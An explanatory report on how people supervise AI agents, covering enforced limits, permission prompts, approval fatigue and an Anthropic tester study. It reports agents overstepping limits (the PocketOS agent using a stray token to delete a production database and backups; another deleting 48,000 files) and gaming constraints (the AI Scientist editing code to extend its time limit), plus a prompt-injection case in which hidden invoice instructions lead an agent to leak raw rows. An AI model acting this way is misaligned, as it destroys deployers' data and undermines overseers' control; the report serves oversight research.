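# Supervising AI agents in mixed teams: how people limit, check, stop and answer for agents' work

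## What a team of people and AI agents is, and what it takes to step in

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (software trained to produce text), plans how to reach a goal, and carries out the plan using other software. While a chatbot can answer a question about an overdue bill, an agent can also email the supplier, correct the record and schedule the payment. In many organisations, people and agents now handle parts of the same job. Somebody in such a mixed team has to keep the agents' work within bounds and correct it when it goes wrong. This supervision includes setting limits beforehand, approving particular actions, watching the agents, stopping them, checking results, reporting problems and answering for the outcome. The hardest part is intervention, meaning any human act that changes what an agent does or reverses what it did.

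Microsoft launched Autopilot, a long-running agent for businesses, in late September 2026, and Google followed with a general workplace agent in early October, according to Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*. In the usual arrangement, Kiplinger says, people set what the agent may do, the agent alerts them when it needs approval, and a running log records each step. This puts a person formally in charge, but that person can still lack the information, attention or time to change anything.

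### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose an AI agent works in accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers, at a mid-sized firm. This example is adapted from an illustration in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). When an invoice arrives, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, then looks for the matching purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. If a document is missing, the agent asks whoever submitted the invoice for it. It then prepares a packet with a summary, links to the documents and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold, and it adds routine invoices to the list for the next payment run. It does all of this without asking for permission, but it cannot release money. A finance manager signs off before any payment leaves.

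When the agent searches the order system or adds a line to the payment list, it is using a tool, which is outside software that the model operates by sending a request in a fixed format. Without tools, a model can only produce text. An agentic workflow is the whole sequence, here from incoming invoice to bank transfer, in which the agent takes some steps and people or ordinary programs take others. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, its tool use and the reasons it gave.

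The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and a different company built the agent. The builder largely decides which records and controls exist, while the deployer decides who has the time and authority to use them. The finance manager is the supervisor, the person the firm expects to notice and correct the agent's failures. This role doesn't depend on job title, so a junior clerk is also a supervisor if the firm counts on the clerk to catch bad packets before they reach the manager.

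### How a goal becomes an action

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes how an agent carries out a task. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. An action layer, meaning the tools, files and outside services connected to the model, carries out the steps. The model revises its plan as it meets errors or missing information, and the process ends with an output and a trace. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". The gap exists because the user leaves the agent to decide how to do the task as well as to do it.

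Suppose the finance manager instructs an agent to pay every valid invoice by its due date. She considers an invoice valid if the firm ordered the goods, received them and agreed the price. The model's plan treats an invoice as valid if it matches an open purchase order. The plan omits the check that the goods were delivered, so it already differs from her goal before the agent processes any invoices.

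An agent's actions can also differ from its plan. An invoice for forty chairs arrives without an order number, and the plan calls for matching it to a purchase order. The agent's search finds no exact match, but it returns an open order to the same supplier for desks, at nearly the same total. The agent attaches the invoice to the desk order, adds the payment to the list, reports in the packet that the invoice was matched to a purchase order, and recommends approval. To the manager, this packet looks like the fifty correct ones around it.

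A similar problem arose with The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. Its testers could cap how long an experiment ran. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. It pursued the goal of finishing but disregarded the time constraint. Even an acceptable result does not prove that an agent worked as people intended. In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent reached a figure within tolerance by a method the scientists rejected.

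Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but still fail. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than a poor one because people grow complacent, though in their primer they support this point more by argument than by measurement.

### Why an agent is not an employee, and why its work is not a chatbot's answer

Firms often give agents names and job titles, but the comparison with staff fails first on sanctions. Wiles and colleagues point out that a manager can reward, discipline, retrain or reassign a person, but can't hold an AI system to account in that way. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and that some person has to be responsible for the process. The prospect of a bad review gives a human clerk a reason to work carefully even when the manager isn't watching. Managers can't rely on that with an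 agent, so they have to use permissions and checks instead.

Economists worry that anyone who does work on another's behalf may have interests of their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), which compares handing work to AI with delegation inside organisations, judges that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act in undesirable ways. That judgement calls for some caution, because in July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For an invoice agent, a problem like the desk order is still more likely than a hidden agenda.

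That mistake also shows that an agent lacks much of the knowledge its colleagues take for granted. A new clerk who found no order number would probably ask someone, and would already know that an order for desks can't cover chairs. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, warn that a person who thinks of an agent as a teammate may assume it has the organisation's context when it doesn't. They also found that people who think of an agent as an expert may stop questioning it, while people who think of it as an intern may waste time on work it already does reliably. The label alone may matter, since Wiles and colleagues found in an experiment that some managers caught fewer errors in documents labelled as the work of an "AI employee".

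Agents are also typically several times faster than skilled people on the tasks they complete, the evaluation organisation METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that misunderstands a matching rule can apply the mistake to a whole queue of invoices before somebody notices, where a clerk would get only a handful wrong.

Checking an agent is also a different job from checking a chatbot. A chatbot produces one output per query, and a wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) stress in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an agent can change things outside the conversation. By the time the finance manager opens the packet for the chairs, the agent has put the payment on the list and may have emailed people about it. She can take the payment off the list, but she can't undo an email that a supplier has already read. The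 position of a checkpoint, a fixed point at which the agent must wait for a decision, therefore matters more than the number of checkpoints. For the same reason, Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint placed after the payment "records consent too late".

### In the loop and on the loop

In writing about oversight, a person is "in the loop" when the system needs their input to continue, typically a decision or an approval. A person is "on the loop" when the system runs by itself while they watch and can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, they authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, their responses help to train the system. An agent's user can have all of these duties at once, while also wanting the work done.

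The finance manager is in the loop for the release of money and, at best, on the loop for everything else. If nobody looks at the agent's emails or its matching until a packet arrives, she is not on the loop for those steps, even if the firm's policy document says she is. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop.

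How long agents run between human inputs therefore matters. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, the median stretch was about 45 seconds, The Decoder reports from the company's own study. But the top 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, and takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, found the top 0.1% running for more than an hour in a separate proprietary data set on Claude Code.

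Much larger figures also circulate, such as METR's "time horizon", but METR says this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works alone. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the best models at tasks that take a person about a working week, with weaker results where the work calls for judgment. This figure is second-hand and covers mostly tidy, checkable tasks.

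Agents' results on real work are more modest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company without human help. They need more help on longer tasks. Help Net Security reports that, in an earlier OpenAI account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage in practice, and that the gap is growing. Even on his reading, the tasks that agents can manage are getting longer. This makes the supervisor's job awkward, because agents can run long enough for her attention to wander but still often need her on longer tasks.

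### What a supervisor needs before she can step in

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and which controls exist. Observation is the ability to see and interpret the agent's work, including its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control is the ability to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or data or requiring confirmation for certain actions. Intervention is stepping in to find and fix a problem in time, by pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or by rolling back its work. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

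In the systems they observed, Passi and Singh found that builders put the most effort into intervention, some into control, and the least into knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has been doing. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agents, mostly research papers, and found that traces were clearly visible in 37, while the placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6 and recovery from a bad action in 2. The two findings can both be true even though they seem opposed, because Passi and Singh looked at working products while Shi and DiFranzo looked at public descriptions, and because a long trace that nobody can interpret in time is not yet observation in Passi and Singh's sense. Shi and DiFranzo also limit their claim to what is publicly visible, since a builder may have controls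 it doesn't describe.

It helps to take a single intervention apart more finely than the four conditions do. For the finance manager to stop the payment for the chairs, six things have to hold:

- She has to notice that this packet deserves a second look, although its summary resembles all the others.
- She has to understand what happened, namely that the order number came from the agent's search and not from the supplier.
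- She has to judge whether it is wrong. The firm may well owe the money under some other order, and holding a good invoice has a cost too.
- She has to be entitled to act. Refusing a payment is her decision, but pausing the agent while someone looks at its other matches may belong to the IT department.
- She needs a means that works. A refusal that holds the payment does nothing about an email already sent, and may not prevent the agent from submitting the same packet tomorrow.
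- She has to act in time. For the payment, time is on her side, because the agent must wait for her signature. Nothing waits for her before the emails go out.

If any one of these fails, the intervention fails, however good the others are. Shi and DiFranzo reach a similar conclusion about the technical system. They follow one action from permission to repair and find that a single missing connection breaks the path.

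Small weaknesses in each link can make an intervention much less likely to succeed. Suppose the manager's authority is beyond doubt, which leaves five links, and each holds 90% of the time, independently of the rest. A manager who is good at every part of the job would then complete about 59% of the interventions needed (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If her authority is also only 90% certain, the figure falls to 53%. For all five links to hold together 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

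The 90% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and independence is a simplification. Real failures tend to share causes. At the end of the month the same overload makes the manager slower to notice, quicker to accept the summary and later to act, so her failures bunch together on the same invoices. Bunching raises the overall figure, to 90% in the extreme case where all five links fail on exactly the same occasions, though it also means that the failures come when the queue is longest. Links can pull against each other too: the minutes she spends understanding a packet are minutes she no longer has for acting on it. If the five never failed on the same occasion, the figure would be 50%. (The multiplication is exact if each 90% stands for the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held, but those are harder numbers to come by.)

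Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed can't be higher than the chance that the least reliable one does. If the manager notices only half of the bad packets, she can stop no more than half of the bad payments, even with a stop button that works every time.

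## Setting limits before an agent starts work

Several of those conditions are easier to meet before the agent starts than while it is running. If the invoice agent can't access the email system, nobody has to catch a bad email before it goes out. In prior control, people decide in advance what the agent should do, what it can access and where it has to wait.

People can limit an agent in advance with instructions or enforced limits, which are easy to confuse. An instruction is text that the model reads, such as "never use an order number that the supplier did not quote". An enforced limit is part of the software around the model, such as an account that can read the order system but can't change it, a daily spending cap or a blocked command. An agent that disregards an instruction can still carry out the action, whereas an enforced limit stops it and returns an error message.

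### Instructions and enforced limits

An agent can misread an instruction, as the invoice agent did when its plan treated "valid" as "matches an open order". It can also lose an instruction, because a model works from a limited amount of text at a time, and on a long task the surrounding software may shorten or drop the early part, where the rules were. Outsiders can also plant competing instructions, which is called prompt injection. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to recommend approval. None of these problems gives the agent access it doesn't already have, such as a bank login.

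Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, compares an instruction to a height-limit sign at the entrance to a parking garage, and an enforced limit to a steel bar hung at the same height. Drivers can ignore the sign, but the bar stops any vehicle that is too tall. He built a permit gate for agents and patched it repeatedly, but each patch left a new way around it, and he concluded that the gate was still only a sign. A software control that an agent can go around therefore works only as an instruction.

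The usual remedy is to put the limit somewhere the agent can't change it. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application may do. Separate software enforces it by checking the agents' interactions with tools, data and each other, so safety doesn't depend on the agents limiting themselves. Their prototype of the main mechanisms shows that the design can run, but not how well it would work in a busy company.

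Security engineers have long applied a similar idea, called least privilege, to human users by giving each account only the access it needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) adapt it to agents in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In their version, an agent's access grows or shrinks with its current task, whereas a human employee typically keeps the same account for years. They found the principle in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, and call it one of the clearest areas of agreement on agents, though it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

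Limits also have to work together. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that an agent needs restrictions on both the files it can touch and the network connections it can make, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to one to get around limits on the other. An invoice agent with read-only access to suppliers' bank details can't alter them, but it can still leak them if it can email anyone.

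Enforced limits can't replace instructions, however. Access rights can't define what the finance manager means by a valid invoice, and when the agent attached the chairs to the desk order, it used only access it was supposed to have. Limits restrict how much damage an agent can do, but the quality of its work within them still depends on what it understood.

### Agreeing on a plan and splitting the task

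In joint planning, the agent drafts the steps it intends to take and the supervisor corrects the draft before the agent starts work. This would have given the finance manager a good chance of catching the missing delivery check. The plan would have read "match the invoice to an open purchase order, then add it to the payment list", and she knows that her firm doesn't pay for goods it hasn't received. Correcting the plan fixes every invoice in the queue, instead of only the one in the packet being reviewed.

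A plan can't list every obstacle, so it should include what the agent does when it gets stuck. If an invoice has no order number, the agent should stop and ask, since the trouble with the chairs began when it looked for a workaround. Even an approved plan is only an instruction unless software enforces it.

Splitting the task makes this easier. Luo and Leon-Garcia draw an application as a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and software can inspect or block what passes along the links between them. The invoice job splits into four parts: reading the invoice, finding the order, confirming delivery and drafting the entry for the payment list. Each part should produce something that a person or an ordinary program can compare with a record the agent didn't write. For example, a program can check the order number against the text of the invoice, and the delivery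 against the warehouse's receipts. The check on the chairs would then fail at the second part, because the desk order's number isn't on the supplier's invoice. A few lines of conventional code could catch that, so the manager wouldn't have to spot it in a tidy packet.

The parts can also have separate permissions. The part that finds the order only needs to read the order system. If that is all it's allowed to do, it can't send an email by mistake.

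When work is split into parts, every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. Two invoices for the same delivery might each match the order and the warehouse receipt, and the firm would pay twice. Bengio and colleagues quote a similar warning from OpenAI that an incident may come from the order and combination of an agent's actions when no single component has failed. At least one check therefore has to cover the parts together, in this case by blocking a second payment for the same delivery.

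### Sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do

A supervisor can't approve every step, and an agent that can do nothing alone is of little use, so somebody has to decide which actions need approval. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any boundary the user has set. Bengio and colleagues suggest matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. How soon somebody would notice an error also matters, because people can only reverse mistakes they know about.

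These factors fit into a short procedure, applied to one type of action at a time:

1. Does the agent's job require this action? If not, remove the access.
2. Could a mistake be serious, either because it reaches many people or records or because it touches money, personal data or passwords? If not, let the agent act, and log anything it changes.
3. If a mistake could be serious, can somebody undo it? If not, require approval.
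4. If somebody can undo it, will anyone notice before the chance to undo it has passed? If so, logging is enough. If not, treat the action as irreversible and require approval.

For the invoice agent, the answers come out roughly as follows.

| Action | Seriousness of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | When would an error surface? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search orders and delivery records | Low | Nothing to undo | In later checks | Runs freely |
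| Email a standard request for a missing document | Low, one recipient | No | Within days | Logged, with a daily cap |
| List an invoice for payment when the order number and delivery both check out | Money, one supplier | Yes, until the payment run | At sign-off | Logged |
| Attach an invoice with no order number to an order | Money, one supplier | Yes, until the payment run | Perhaps never | Needs approval |
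| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Only before the next payment | When the supplier complains | Forbidden |
| Release a payment | Money leaves the firm | Seldom | After the fact | Forbidden |

The fourth row is the one that differs from how the agent works now. Attaching an invoice to the wrong order is technically reversible, since the manager can take the payment off the list until the run goes out. But the packet looks like all the others, so she probably won't know to remove it.

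Putting the table in the agent's prompt gives the agent instructions but doesn't enforce them. To enforce them, the firm would give the agent read-only access to the order system, no write access to supplier records and no banking credentials. It would also have the payment software hold any entry whose order number doesn't appear on the original invoice. The software has to read the invoice directly, because checking the entry against a form the agent filled in would only compare the agent's claims with each other.

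Caps limit how many actions an agent can take, which a table of single actions doesn't cover. Without a cap, the number of bad actions is roughly the rate at which the agent makes them multiplied by the time until someone notices. Suppose an agent sends 30 emails an hour with the wrong file attached, and the first complaint arrives after six hours. By then, 180 people have the wrong file. A cap of 20 emails a day would limit that to 20. The cap doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it limits the harm even if nobody understands the fault.

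### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who published his account on X while the company was still trying to recover.

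According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an API token (a password between programs) that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production database, which customers were using, and the backups kept on the same volume.

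The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the missing data had been recovered.

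No supervisor can read a command, understand it and stop it in nine seconds, so any safeguard that could have saved the PocketOS database had to be in place beforehand. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports a similar case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The agent did have instructions. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them, in a reply he calls a confession. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and the deletion went through Railway's interface, so the rule didn't strictly cover it. A sensible person would have applied the rule to databases too, but the agent evidently didn't. Crane says that the project's own rules also failed. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked for reasons afterwards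 will produce plausible ones. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found even the reasoning a model writes out as it works doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

PocketOS had no enforced limit between its test environment and its live one. Crane believed it did, because the agent was working in the test environment and the token was meant for domains, but the token gave access to the whole account.

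### Whose fault it was

Crane blames two suppliers. He writes that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but they didn't stop this one. Cursor also has a Plan Mode, which is meant to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves a plan. He says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in that feature in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite explicit orders to halt.

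He criticizes Railway more harshly. Its interface deleted a live volume without asking for confirmation, Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, and in his view every token effectively gave full control of the account.

Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the central facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token had account-wide access, and the deletion took effect at once. But he disputes the claim that Railway had no narrower tokens. It offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. He also writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion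 had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his account of the backups. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, interprets his post as admitting some culpability.

Other people blamed PocketOS. Information Age reports that social media users accused Crane of allowing the agent too much access, and that he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the loss on a decision to give the agent access to production code. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Crane's account contradicts both, since he says the task was in staging.

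The two descriptions differ less than they seem to. PocketOS may well have assigned the agent to staging only, but it ran the agent where it could read a file containing a token for the whole account. When setting limits, an agent's access is everything it can reach, including things nobody meant to give it. If a colleague had saved the bank login in a spreadsheet on a shared drive, the invoice agent would be able to release payments, even though they are marked "forbidden" in the last row of the table.

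On the evidence available, Railway had the simplest means of preventing the loss. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to cancel. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes, so every customer can now reverse a deletion, even if they store their tokens carelessly. PocketOS, which had no recent backup of its own outside Railway, and Cursor, whose guardrails didn't block the command, also bear some responsibility. Crane reaches a similar conclusion, writing that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and asking for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself.

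### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Limits that suit an agent's first week may be tighter than necessary by its sixth month. Bengio and colleagues recommend what they call graduated autonomy, in which supervisors start with strict approval requirements and relax them as the agent proves reliable. The reason is that supervisors have limited attention. Agents now carry out chains of actions too long for anyone to approve step by step, and people who confirm one harmless request after another stop reading them. Once a record shows where an agent is dependable, supervisors can focus elsewhere. Amazon's cloud division has a version that also automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when the system detects a security event.

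This is more sensible than fixing the limits once and forgetting them, but it assumes that past reliability predicts future behaviour, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 invoices without a known error. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong would still produce such a record about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean invoices can't rule out a 1% error rate with much confidence. Ruling out a 0.1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000. Mistakes that nobody catches, like the desk order, also count as successes in the record. If reviewers miss half of the errors, the same 300 invoices are compatible with an error rate of 2%.

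This arithmetic also depends on the next invoice resembling the last 300. Watching an agent process many invoices with clear order numbers reveals little about what it will do when the number is missing. At PocketOS, the agent was doing a routine task when it met an obstacle and did something nobody had asked for. A record of routine tasks done well would not have shown how it would respond to that obstacle.

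Changes to the agent make its past record an even weaker guide to how it will perform. A new model under the same product name may misread different instructions and fail on different invoices. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to signal material changes to a model, such as an upgrade, so that deployers can renew the agent's credentials. They also say validation should be repeated for as long as the agent operates. Even without an update, an agent that stores memories of past work can start to behave differently. They cite work from Shanghai AI Lab in which particular incidents in an agent's experience degraded its safety behaviour. Their evidence for graduated autonomy is mainly that developers and official frameworks agree on it, and they describe their findings as exploratory. This agreement is some reason to think the approach is practical, but it doesn't show whether firms that follow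 it have fewer accidents.

Autonomy is easier to defend when an agent earns it for one type of action at a time. The finance manager might open only one in ten packets, chosen at random, when the order number and delivery check out, but still review every invoice without an order number. She would keep the caps and continue to withhold bank access, since these limits take none of her attention and protect the firm in cases the agent's record doesn't cover. When the builder changes the model, she would go back to opening every packet until the agent had worked through a test set of old invoices, including the forty chairs, for which the firm already knows the right answers.

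## Approving actions one at a time

Even after the limits are set, some actions still need a person's decision. Agents usually request it through a permission prompt, which asks someone to approve one particular action before the agent takes it. For instance, a programming agent shows the command it proposes to run, with buttons to allow or refuse it. A permission prompt can appear whenever the agent proposes something its settings don't already allow, whereas a checkpoint has a fixed place in the workflow.

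The case for permission prompts is that if a person has to approve every risky action, no harmful action goes ahead without someone agreeing to it. That agreement protects people only if the reviewer sees what the agent is actually about to do, can tell a harmful action from a harmless one, is free to refuse, and is paying attention.

### Whether the prompt shows the real action

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and attributed 31 of them to uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of products from May, found that most prompts in use showed a raw command on a single line. A few products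 displayed "Allow this action?" without any context.

Even an accurate prompt can omit information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the invoice agent's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's rule, but the prompt doesn't mention that the agent copied the raw rows into it several steps earlier.

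Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rule. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original rule and a full log approved 32.5%. A last group got the same facts as the log, but with the combined effect of the agent's steps stated in one sentence above the buttons, and still approved 24.2%. Only 20 people used each version, and the difference between the last two could be chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the information itself rather than the way it was presented.

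### Whether the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used prompts that described each action in plain words rather than technical language. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its job, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

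The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they could tell the two apart, but not reliably. About a third let the assistant read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Overreach isn't always harmful, and 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

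The invoice agent's request is harder to judge than a lounge pass. A manager needs the firm's records to tell whether an order for desks covers forty chairs, and even an approval prompt in plain English won't help her if she doesn't have them in front of her.

### Whether the reviewer is free to refuse

A supervisor with full authority to reject an agent's actions may still find it hard to do so. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee felt that approvals defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Mitchell and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. Reviewers have a reason to approve an agent's output if they benefit from it or if their targets reward volume. If the finance manager's performance review depends on paying suppliers on time,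 every invoice she holds counts against her.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That's plausible, but rejecting a plan is different from refusing a single command. Someone who rejects a plan may only want a step changed, which is easy to do before the agent has started. Most single commands are harmless, so users have less reason to refuse them.

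Many users switch approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 48% of active command-line users had also written standing rules that let the agent run practically any code. Of the 290 reports of damaged files, 80 involved actions that the user's settings had approved automatically.

### Whether the reviewer is paying attention

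Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. An approval rate alone can't show inattention, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

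People's accounts of their own habits are more telling. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 survey respondents about prompts, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. Of just 16 AI agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 read prompts carefully and 13 had clicked "Always Allow" to make prompts go away.

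*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for open-source projects. Between the earliest and latest tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become lenient about everything. But the agents received updates that year, and the study didn't directly measure whether their code improved. If the code did improve, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

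### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Planting a request known to be dangerous avoids this difficulty, because approving it is always a mistake. Anthropic did this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

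Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the one dangerous command each was shown. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Because each tester saw only one such command, the decline compares different people, and those who click fastest may also reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

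Anthropic also reports 800 commands that only the check blocked and 6 that only the tester refused. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both the check and human reviewers, and stopped any command that either one flagged, would have stopped 943, a catch rate of 89.6%. The check alone would have caught 89.0% and the reviewers alone 13.6%.

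The testers did worst on the commands that the check missed, which is where the firm would most need them. They refused only 5.2% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

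This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a check running alongside them. They might relax further, or read more carefully because they see fewer prompts. The calculation is also based on the reviewers in this study, and more careful reviewers could catch more. Someone who caught half of the 116 missed commands would have raised the total to about 94.5%.

### How far to trust the result

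Anthropic was testing its own product to support a change that also lets its agents run longer without pausing. The testers weren't protecting their own systems, so a mistake had no consequences for them, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The study tested only commands that were visibly harmful, so it doesn't show how either reviewer would handle something like the desk order, where the action is ordinary but based on incorrect facts. The check also let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

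Anthropic also has evidence from real work, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because a model did the grading.

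Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tester study. The closest comparisons are the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, in which people did considerably better.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | What they saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a session | An ordinary prompt with a dangerous command | 13.6% |
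| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | The rule, the history and the combined effect | 75.8% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | A plain description | 59.6% |

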